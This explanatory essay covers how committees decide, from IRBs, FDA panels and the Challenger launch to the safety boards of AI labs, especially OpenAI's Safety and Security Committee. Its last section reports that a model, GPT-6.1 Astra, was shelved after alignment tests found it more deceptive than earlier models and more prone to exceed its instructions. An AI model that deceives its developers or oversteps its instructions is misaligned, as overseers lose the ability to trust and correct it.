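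If a chair is no better informed than the other members, this wastes much of what they know. Suppose 12 members each estimate the best interest rate, and their errors are independent and equally large on average. If the chair's estimate has half the weight and the other 11 share the rest equally, the weights can be squared and added up to find out how many equal opinions the result is worth:

1 / (0.5² + 11 × (0.5/11)²) = 3.7

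If the chair's judgment carries half the weight, the committee is about as accurate as one with fewer than four equally weighted members. That weighting would be best only if the chair's typical error were about 30% as large as any other member's.

The estimate of Burns's influence is less certain than it appears. A chair who proposes what the committee seems likely to accept will look powerful even when following the members. But members may have adjusted the rates they asked for to match what they thought Burns wanted, which would hide some of his influence.

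*Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) compares four models of how central banks decide. In the first, the chair dictates the policy. In the second, the chair controls which proposal gets a vote. In the third, a simple majority decides. In the fourth, the interest rate stays the same unless a supermajority agrees to change it. The fourth model best fitted the decisions of all five banks in the study, including the Federal Reserve, even though the banks' formal rules differed.

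This is consistent with the finding about Burns, because a chair can strongly influence which change a committee considers and still need most members to accept it. The result also suggests that unwritten habits may matter more than the chair's official powers, so removing one of those powers might not achieve much. However, an interest rate is easier to compromise on than a yes-or-no decision, so neither estimate measures how much influence the chair of a drug panel has.

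### A dispute over who chose the speakers

People other than the chair can also control the agenda. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. In late 2011 it considered two studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals, and unanimously recommended that journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that could help someone repeat the work.

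The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of the other.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had voted with the minority, complained in a letter to the NIH, which provided the board's staff. He argued that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted, and that members had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. The NIH rejected the accusation and said the meeting had been a fair review of new information.

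The reversal itself doesn't prove that anyone rigged the meeting. The researchers had revised and clarified their papers, and members had heard new arguments about how the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, so the board had good reason to reconsider. Six members still voted against the second paper, so the speakers didn't persuade everyone.

But the speakers would have needed to persuade only a few people to change the result. If three of the 12 members in the majority had voted the other way, the vote would have been tied. Nobody can know how those members would have voted after hearing different experts. The complaint would have been easier to judge if the board had recorded members' private opinions before the presentations and let those who opposed publication choose some of the speakers.

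*An ethnographic study of group decision making*, which examined the committees that oversee British clinical trials, found that the chair was central to decisions but that reports from the trial's own team partly determined what the chair focused on. Replacing a domineering chair won't help much if the people whose work is under review still choose what the committee reads.

### Should the chair speak last, or not vote?

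The easiest remedy is for the chair to give an opinion last. Cooper and McNair say that a forceful first speaker can win over a board whose majority had planned to refuse a study, and they advise chairs to think about whom they call on first. They don't support this claim with data from IRBs, but it is consistent with experiments in which people hear others' answers before giving their own. Having the chair speak last also gives junior members some of the protection of junior-first voting without having to rank the members.

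The chair can still give away an opinion by asking one side harder questions or by summing up too early. A chair who knows an important fact should share it early but save their opinion about it for later. It also helps if the chair can't choose the speaking order on the spot. STScI's *Guidelines for Discussion Panel Chairs*, written for the panels that allot time on a space telescope, tells chairs to set an order for each discussion and announce it to the panel.

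Some committees might prefer a chair who doesn't vote. The table shows how this affects a nine-member committee that decides by simple majority. Each member is right 70% of the time, half of the products are dangerous, and a tie means refusal.

| What the chair does | Committee is right |
|---|---|
| Votes at the same time as everyone else | 90.1% |
| Doesn't vote | 87.4% |
| Votes first, and one member copies the chair | 87.4% |
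| Votes first, and two members copy the chair | 81.8% |
| Votes first, and three members copy the chair | 74.9% |

Removing the chair's vote does as much damage as having one member copy it, so it's worth doing if it stops two or more members from copying. But a simultaneous vote also stops them and keeps the chair's knowledge. Letting the chair vote only to break ties doesn't reduce the chair's voting power on this nine-member committee, because the ninth vote can change the result only when the other eight split 4 to 4.

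The first two rows of the table assume that members vote independently, but they may not if the chair has argued for one side throughout the meeting. A chair who wants to argue a case could hand the meeting over to a deputy for that item. Oklahoma State University gives its chair a vote but expects the chair to encourage members to speak their minds on every study. Doing both well takes some skill. In the survey of grant reviewers, nearly a third of respondents thought their latest panel's chair hadn't been effective at guiding the discussion and limiting bias.

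A committee should tell readers of its advice whether the chair voted. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting how expert panels reach agreement, asks panels to state whether the people managing the process could also vote.

### A second reviewer who hasn't read the first review

A dominant lead reviewer is harder to deal with than a dominant chair, because the reviewer often does know more than the other members, who may then fail to notice what the reviewer missed. Suppose a careful reader would spot a serious flaw in a study 60% of the time. One reviewer misses it 40% of the time, and two who work independently both miss it 16% of the time. If the second reviewer just endorses the first review in half of all cases, both miss it 28% of the time, which halves the benefit of adding a second reviewer.

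Many boards already assign two reviewers. The University of Nebraska Medical Center assigns at least two to each new study and usually adds a non-scientist. But having two reviewers doesn't make them independent. Under BYU's *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance*, the second reviewer speaks after the first and may simply agree. BYU also asks for written comments at least 24 hours before the meeting, which would be a good safeguard if neither reviewer could see the other's comments before submitting their own.

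*Best practices to engender a more balanced IRB input* suggests pairing a scientist with a non-scientist and having both present their comments before the board deliberates. This guarantees that at least one non-scientist speaks. The pairing may be less useful for finding technical flaws, since a lawyer probably won't notice that a study used the wrong statistical test. A very risky study may need two independent experts and a lay reviewer.

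The main drawback of adding a second reviewer is the time it takes. If a thorough review takes four hours, a board that considers 20 studies a year would need another 80 hours, and many members are volunteers. Asking everyone to read everything would take far more time. In PRIM&R's *IRB review set-up*, Cooper proposes a compromise in which every voting member reads the study protocol but only the assigned reviewers read the whole submission. Members who have read the protocol can at least tell when the lead reviewer has left something out.

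### Facts before recommendations

Lead reviewers could also delay their recommendations. The NIH's instructions already put the summary before the recommendation, but both belong to the same short presentation. The board could instead stop after the summary, let members ask questions and have everyone write down a private judgement. The reviewer would recommend approval or refusal only after that. This adds a few minutes per study, and members still hear the expert's opinion before they vote.

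No trial on an IRB has tested whether this pause improves decisions, but the experiments on written first answers suggest that it probably would. A reviewer can still influence the others by choosing which facts to present. To limit this, Lidz suggests that the chair use a checklist to make sure the board has dealt with every criterion before moving on. The checklist would have exposed the missing comparisons of risk and benefit in the recorded meetings, and using it takes almost no effort.

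Cooper and McNair recommend a few other simple changes. Chairs should address all members the same way, rather than calling one "Professor Smith" and another "Linda." Chairs should also reject the idea that non-scientists ought to discuss only the consent form, and remind members that an IRB decides by majority and doesn't need a consensus.

Rotating the chair is harder to recommend. It prevents one person from shaping every decision for ten years, and members may find it easier to contradict someone who will soon be an ordinary member again. But an experienced chair remembers how the board handled similar studies and can stop it from treating two researchers differently for no reason. A new chair may also depend more on the staff, who would then control the agenda. Rotating every two or three years seems better than changing chairs at every meeting, though no study described here compares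 the two.

It will be hard to tell which of these remedies protects people best. HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* acknowledges that there are no validated measures of how well IRBs protect the people in studies. A board can still measure influence by collecting private judgements before each meeting and checking how often split opinions end up on the chair's side or the lead reviewer's. Suppose that in 19 of 20 such cases the final decision matched the lead reviewer's first opinion, including several in which most members had initially disagreed. Unless the reviewer kept supplying new facts, the board is probably relying too much on one person.

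## What to do with a single dissenter

Even when the chair and the lead reviewer hold back, a committee will sometimes vote 8 to 1, and it can't tell how much weight the majority deserves until it knows why the dissenter voted no. Suppose nine members start from even odds that a drug is acceptable, vote independently and are each right 70% of the time. A vote of 8 to 1 for the drug then puts the odds that it is acceptable at about 377 to 1, high enough that ignoring the dissenter would seem reasonable. This calculation assumes that all nine judged equally good evidence. If only the dissenter noticed that two patients in the trial had liver failure, the other eight votes are worth much less.

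### How one ally changes other people's answers

A dissenter also affects how freely everyone else votes. In Asch's line experiments, having one partner who answered truthfully cut subjects' errors by about three quarters. FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, gives a larger drop, from 32% to 5%. Subjects felt warmly towards the partner and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason they disagreed with the majority.

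Asch then tested whether the partner had to be right. In one version, the majority chose the worst line and the partner chose one that was wrong but closer to the correct length. The majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. In another version, the partner made the worst choice and the majority made a less serious mistake. Errors then fell to 9%, although nobody else chose the correct line.

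It's not obvious why the more badly mistaken partner helped more. Perhaps subjects found it easier to give a third answer once they had heard two different wrong ones. In any case, a panel member who objects to a drug for a poor reason may make it easier for a colleague with a better reason to speak, so a chair shouldn't hurry past a weak objection.

Losing an ally can undo the benefit of having one. In a further experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. He then joined the majority, and the subjects began making about as many errors as people who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

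If two members of an ethics board doubt that a study is safe, and one gives in during the discussion so that the board can report a unanimous decision, the other may well give in too. A member who has honestly changed their mind should say which fact or argument persuaded them, so that the remaining doubter can judge whether it answers their own concern.

### What a persistent minority can achieve

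In Asch's experiments, the dissenter helped people say what they already saw. Serge Moscovici, a French social psychologist, asked whether a minority could also change what the majority thought. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment he published with Lage and Naffrechoux in 1969. After a test showed that everyone had normal color vision, four real participants and two confederates looked at blue slides and named the color aloud.

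When both confederates called every slide green, the participants said "green" in 8.42% of their answers. When the confederates said "green" only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25%, close to the 0.25% in a control group. Afterwards, each participant privately judged a series of colors from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent minority started calling the colors green earlier in the series than the control group did.

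In a 1976 experiment, Moscovici and Lage compared the influence of a consistent minority with that of a majority. Participants said "green" 40% of the time when four consistent confederates were grouped with two participants, and 10% of the time when two consistent confederates were grouped with four. Yet only the consistent minority changed how participants judged colors in the later test.

Moscovici concluded that people follow a majority in public without thinking much about the question, and that they publicly reject a minority but privately examine its claim. His account of minorities has held up better than his account of majorities. In 1994, Wood, Lundgren and colleagues combined 97 experiments and found that minorities influenced private and indirect answers more than public ones, but that majorities also changed people's private views.

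Replications have weakened some of Moscovici's more striking evidence. He and Personnaz reported that a minority could even change the afterimage people saw when a blue slide disappeared. When other researchers repeated the experiment, a majority had the same effect, probably because any strange answer made people look harder at the slide.

If dissent mostly changes people's private opinions, an open vote right after an objection will understate its effect. The committee could take a secret straw poll instead, since a member who wouldn't publicly side with a lone toxicologist might do so on paper. The color experiments give little reason to expect large shifts from a single dissenter, though, because even two consistent dissenters changed only about one answer in ten.

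The toxicologist's expertise may be an advantage that those confederates lacked. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, note that researchers often define opinion minorities as having no special competence or status. But expertise won't help if colleagues think the expert has made a mistake. In a version of the line experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, the experimenter told participants that the task involved optical illusions. The minority then had no influence, even in private, while the majority had more than usual.

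A dissenter's consistency also has to look like judgment, not stubbornness. In a 1974 experiment, two confederates who called every slide "green" persuaded fewer people than two who varied their answers with brightness, saying "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. A panel member who objects to every drug resembles the pair who always said "green". A member who objects only when liver enzymes rise above a stated level is just as firm, but the others can see what the objection depends on.

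### Can a committee appoint a dissenter?

A committee that agrees too easily could ask a member to argue the other side. The Catholic Church did this from 1587 to 1983 with its devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned opponent could replace a real dissenter. She describes two tests of this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

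In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and decided by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favored a low amount. Some then read arguments for a high amount from a person who seemed to believe them, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. A third set of groups had no dissent. People who faced the real dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original view.

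Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds and then list solutions. They compared a real dissenter with three devil's advocates, all using the same script. One advocate's own opinion was unknown, another openly disagreed with the assigned position, and another openly agreed with it. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions, and the advocate who agreed with the assigned position did no better than the other two.

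Nemeth's explanation is that people can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, and don't have to consider that this person might be right. This is plausible, but the two experiments measured thoughts and ideas and did not test whether a group reached a correct decision.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt's experiments are closer to what an approval committee does. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member had preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups that agree tend to look for information that supports their favorite, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. Members' confidence seemed to be an important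 part of the reason.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement improved decisions. Groups of three had to find the best of four job candidates, and each member knew facts that the others didn't.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
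| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

In one experiment, groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. Even a mistaken dissenter therefore seems useful, although one who is right is far more useful. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, when 12% of their divided groups and 24% of their agreeing groups chose the best candidate. But their method often failed to produce the disagreement they wanted, so the later experiment is the better test.

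A devil's advocate can still be useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that the technique improves group decisions, perhaps because it gives the discussion more structure. An assigned role can also add something to real disagreement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate.

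Some boards go further and appoint a "red team" member to attack the case for approval. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that appointing someone who already has doubts could backfire, because once the chair announces the role, the others can dismiss that person's sincere objections as part of the job. A real doubter should probably speak as an ordinary member while somebody else takes the role.

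The red-team member will be most useful if the board gives them time and access to the raw data. Nemeth's devil's advocates could only repeat a script. If a red-team member reanalyzes a trial and finds four missing deaths, the others can check that finding whether or not the dissent is sincere. At the end, the red-team member should state their own view and vote accordingly.

A board shouldn't treat an appointed dissenter as a substitute for members who actually disagree. Business Standard's *Book Extract* on contrarian teams recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. Under this approach, an ethics board worried about a new anesthetic would add an anesthetist who has seen similar drugs go wrong, rather than ask a psychiatrist with no objections to argue against it.

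### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch because of the cold. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* bases its account of that evening largely on testimony from people who took part.

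At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA officials in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold O-rings would seal the joint more slowly. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

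Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about thirty.

Around ten engineers and four managers took part in this private caucus. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot that had blown past the seals on an earlier cold flight. Both gave up when nobody seemed to be listening.

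According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. But apart from the objectors, none of them joined the argument in the caucus. Robert Ebeling, who had called the first meeting about the cold that afternoon, agreed with the objectors. The Online Ethics Center notes that he did not confront the managers that night, and that he said ten years later he should have done more.

Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president, Calvin Wiggins, took part in the final review. Nobody polled the engineers. When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

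Boisjoly's silence at that point didn't mean he had changed his mind. He testified that he had made his case and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued with NASA's managers during the break and again after the call. They told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

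The officials who controlled the launch never heard about the dispute. Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, at about 11:30 p.m. and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his level. The launch director, the head of NASA's space flight office and Aldrich all testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, but he was outside the chain of command for the launch.

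Boisjoly and Thompson looked like a minority of two mainly because nobody polled the others. If Mason had asked all fourteen people to write down yes or no, NASA would probably have received a different recommendation, or at least a divided one. Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all the Thiokol engineers opposed it, though he said this after the disaster, when it was easy to say.

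The burden of proof had also shifted during the evening. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't do that, because Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the danger, and soot had passed a seal even on a flight at 75°F. A manager who demanded proof of failure could therefore reject their advice without feeling that he was ignoring evidence.

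The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that pressure to conform doesn't explain the decision to launch on its own. In her account, engineers and managers had spent years redefining O-ring damage as an acceptable risk, one flight at a time, while following NASA's rules. She called this the normalization of deviance. By the night of the teleconference, people who demanded hard data before changing the plan were doing what their organizations had taught them.

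The commission's own evidence supports much of this. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. NASA's booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Boisjoly himself had accepted a rationale for continuing to fly at normal temperatures. The commission also blamed commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

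Polling the engineers could have stopped the Challenger launch, but it would not have fixed any of these problems. Vaughan's argument suggests that a committee also needs to regularly review the risks it has accepted. If it has approved the same exception six times, the next request will seem routine, and even a member with good reasons to object will sound unreasonable.

### What a lone no should set in motion

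A committee can respond to a single dissenting vote by recording it, publishing the reasons, meeting again, letting the dissenter appeal to someone higher up, or stopping the approval.

Recording the vote is easy, but it shows only that somebody disagreed. A written statement of the minority's reasons is much more useful. The dissenter should write it, and the final decision-maker should receive it in full. Lucas received a majority's summary of the Thiokol dispute, which made a serious objection sound like a solved problem. US rules already require committees that oversee animal research to include any minority views in the reports of their twice-yearly inspections.

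A mandatory second meeting gives members time to check the dissenter's claim and may also give them time to change their minds. Butera and colleagues describe a study of how people define drugs in which a minority's influence on private views was still detectable ten days later. A committee could wait a week and have the lead reviewer answer the objection in writing before members vote again.

Animal-research committees provide a good model for a limited right to escalate. They can leave a proposed experiment to one or more designated reviewers, which saves the other members time. But every member must first receive a list of the proposals, and any member can demand that the full committee review one of them. This lets a single member force a proper discussion before an experiment is approved, without giving that member a veto.

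After a vote, a lone dissenter on a drug panel could have the right to send a written objection directly to the official who decides, and to get a written answer before the approval takes effect. This right might have helped McDonald, whose objections went no further than the managers he was arguing against. The right only works if the official can delay the decision and doesn't report to the people whose judgment is in dispute.

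A veto is the strongest option. It amounts to requiring unanimity, which can cause strategic voting and wrong refusals. It also puts more pressure on the dissenter, because colleagues who want the product approved have to change that one person's mind. A veto makes most sense for rare decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. For ordinary approvals, it seems better to give one member power over the procedure and leave the outcome to the majority.

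### Does the final decision-maker notice one no vote?

If a committee only advises, a dissenter might hope that a 10 to 1 vote will make the official who receives it more cautious than an 11 to 0 vote would. Comparing how often the FDA follows unanimous and divided panels can't show whether this happens.

The FDA could follow divided recommendations less often than unanimous ones even if a single no vote made no difference, because divided votes include 6 to 5 as well as 10 to 1. Suppose it followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of divided ones. That 15-point gap would appear if three fifths of the divided votes were lopsided and the FDA followed the same 97% of those but only 60% of the close ones.

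Unclear trial results would also produce a gap, because they make panel members more likely to disagree and the agency's staff more likely to have doubts. The FDA might then reject the advice even if nobody had voted no. A better test would compare 11 to 0 and 10 to 1 votes on similar drugs and check whether the agency's written decisions discuss the dissenter's reasons.

### False alarms and retaliation

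Most lone objections will probably be mistaken if most products are acceptable. Suppose each of nine members independently objects to 30% of dangerous products and 5% of acceptable ones. The table shows how often the committee would have to meet again if the threshold for another meeting were one, two or three objections.

| Objections needed | Dangerous products reconsidered | Acceptable products reconsidered |
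|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 37% |
| 2 | 80% | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.8% |

If one product in twenty is dangerous, a committee that reconsiders after any single objection will meet again about 40 times for every hundred products, and about 35 of those meetings will be false alarms. Members may then stop taking objections seriously. Requiring two objections reduces the total to about 11 meetings, of which seven are false alarms.

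Requiring two objections before the committee responds fails when only one member, such as the sole toxicologist, can recognize the danger, which is when a lone dissenter matters most. A committee could avoid this by matching its response to the number of objections. One objection might require a written answer and fifteen more minutes of discussion, and two might require a second meeting. The committee could also ask objectors to name the harm they expect and the evidence that would change their mind. This would discourage vague complaints without silencing a lone expert.

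Dissenters need protection too, because groups often respond to them with hostility. People direct more of the conversation at a dissenter, mainly to restore agreement, and may eventually reject the person. Butera and colleagues cite evidence that persistent dissenters have less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group can easily get rid of them. The pressure can continue even after a disaster proves them right. According to GlobalSpec, Boisjoly reported that Thiokol's managers and lawyers had advised engineers before a hearing on Challenger to answer only yes or no.

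A named, written objection is useful to the decision-maker but risky for its author. A committee can reduce that risk by letting members ask for further discussion without giving their reasons. After each vote, members could answer a second question by secret ballot, such as "Should we discuss this again before the decision takes effect?" A single yes would reopen the discussion, and the chair wouldn't know who had cast it. If nobody else knew the relevant fact, the objector would still have to raise it eventually, but might find by then that a colleague had the same doubt.

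Where members must sign their objections, the person they are criticizing shouldn't control their reappointment. The committee could also keep a record of what happened to each objection, including those that turned out to be wrong. If members who objected keep losing their seats sooner than members who didn't, members have no real right to dissent, even if the rules grant one.

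## How AI laboratories' safety boards decide and how they could vote

Lab safety boards meet in private, whereas anyone can read an FDA panel's transcript and see how each member voted. The public knows about OpenAI's board mostly from the company's announcements, its agreements with two state attorneys general and testimony in a lawsuit.

Three groups at OpenAI have a say in a major release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from several departments, judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of directors, oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with its concerns. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI published before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, describes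 this process.

Other laboratories have divided the decision differently. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval of plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Both companies revise these policies regularly, so the details may have changed. Two executives deciding together can't split into a majority and a minority, so most of the research on voting doesn't apply to them, though it applies much better to OpenAI's committee.

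### How OpenAI's committee became more independent

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, among them the head of security and the head of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. When Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, the committee had ten members, six of whom worked for the company. An employee who wanted to delay a release would have had to say so in front of Altman.

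This arrangement lasted less than four months. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a smaller committee without Altman or the other employees. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Nakasone, the technology founder Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. The committee could now delay a release, though OpenAI said the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board".

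The committee's powers became part of a legal settlement in October 2025. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had to keep control of the company, and the committee had to remain part of the Foundation's board.

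According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity, not what shareholders stand to gain.

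Kolter said that these agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Before the agreements, OpenAI could have changed those powers whenever it liked, but now it has to tell the attorneys general in advance.

### Does a release need the committee's approval?

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for the committee to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and also confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release. These two descriptions of the committee's power could lead to different results when its members are divided. A release that needs approval waits until enough members vote yes, whereas one that the committee can only halt goes ahead until enough members vote to stop it.

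The agreement doesn't contain a voting rule, so this example assumes that the committee decides by simple majority. The committee had four members in November 2025. If each is right about 80% of models, they will split 2 to 2 in 15.4% of cases. If a release needs a majority in favor, the committee will let through 2.7% of dangerous models and block 18.1% of acceptable ones. If a majority is instead needed to stop a release, the same votes will let through 18.1% of dangerous models, almost seven times as many, and block 2.7% of acceptable ones.

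The exact terms are in a contract between the Foundation and the company. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't made them public. The coalition also wants OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. This request seems modest, since neither document would need to reveal anything about a particular model.

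### Two formal requests for delay

In his 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. He gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from being a nonprofit. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

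The two formal delays are some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the company, which critics had doubted it would ever do. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and argued that there was no evidence of it ever having done so, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

These delays don't show how independent the committee is, though. If management never pushed back, it may respect the committee, or the committee may only have asked for delays that management could easily accept. It would help to know how long the delays were, what the company changed during them and whether the members agreed. A two-month delay that let a competitor release first would be stronger evidence of independence than a two-day delay to finish a report.

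### Who decided on Astra?

OpenAI made two difficult release decisions in September 2026. The first was on GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. It released the model two days later.

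OpenAI didn't mention the Safety and Security Committee in that announcement or in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model. The committee presumably reviewed the release, since overseeing major releases is its job. But readers can't tell from either document whether it approved Astra unanimously, asked for any of the delays or had doubts. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of a July security incident involving other models.

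On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

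It isn't clear whether the committee had any part in this. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and doesn't mention the committee. If the staff recommended against release and the leadership agreed, the committee might never have had to vote. Kolter testified months before either Astra decision, so neither can be one of the two delays he described.

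If staff usually stop the most dangerous models before the committee reviews them, the committee's approval rate will make it look less careful than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed releases are dangerous and staff withdraw eight of those. The committee then reviews 92 models, two of which are dangerous. If it blocks both and approves the rest, it will have made no mistakes, but its 98% approval rate would look like rubber-stamping.

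Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make it. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor that cares less about safety could take advantage of the delay. This commercial pressure is a strong argument for some outside check. An FDA panel advises an agency that doesn't sell drugs, while OpenAI's committee may be the last body to review a model before the public gets it.

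### Overlapping boards and missing staff

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra. Its main complaint about independence was that every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second director who served only the Foundation by late October, and OpenAI hadn't yet named one. The two directors it had added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

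The coalition also found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, and its committee members are part-time. During the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Musk's lawyer told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The coalition similarly dates the first full-time hires to March 2026.

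Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of the assessment's five authors, had anticipated this problem. In 2025 he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

The Foundation seems to have the legal power to fix this. Under the California agreement, the company must give it the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But almost everyone on that board is also a director of the company, which would have to pay.

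OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. This also worries the coalition, which considers the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the new one. OpenAI says in the new document that it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework, including where its own practices go beyond what the law requires.

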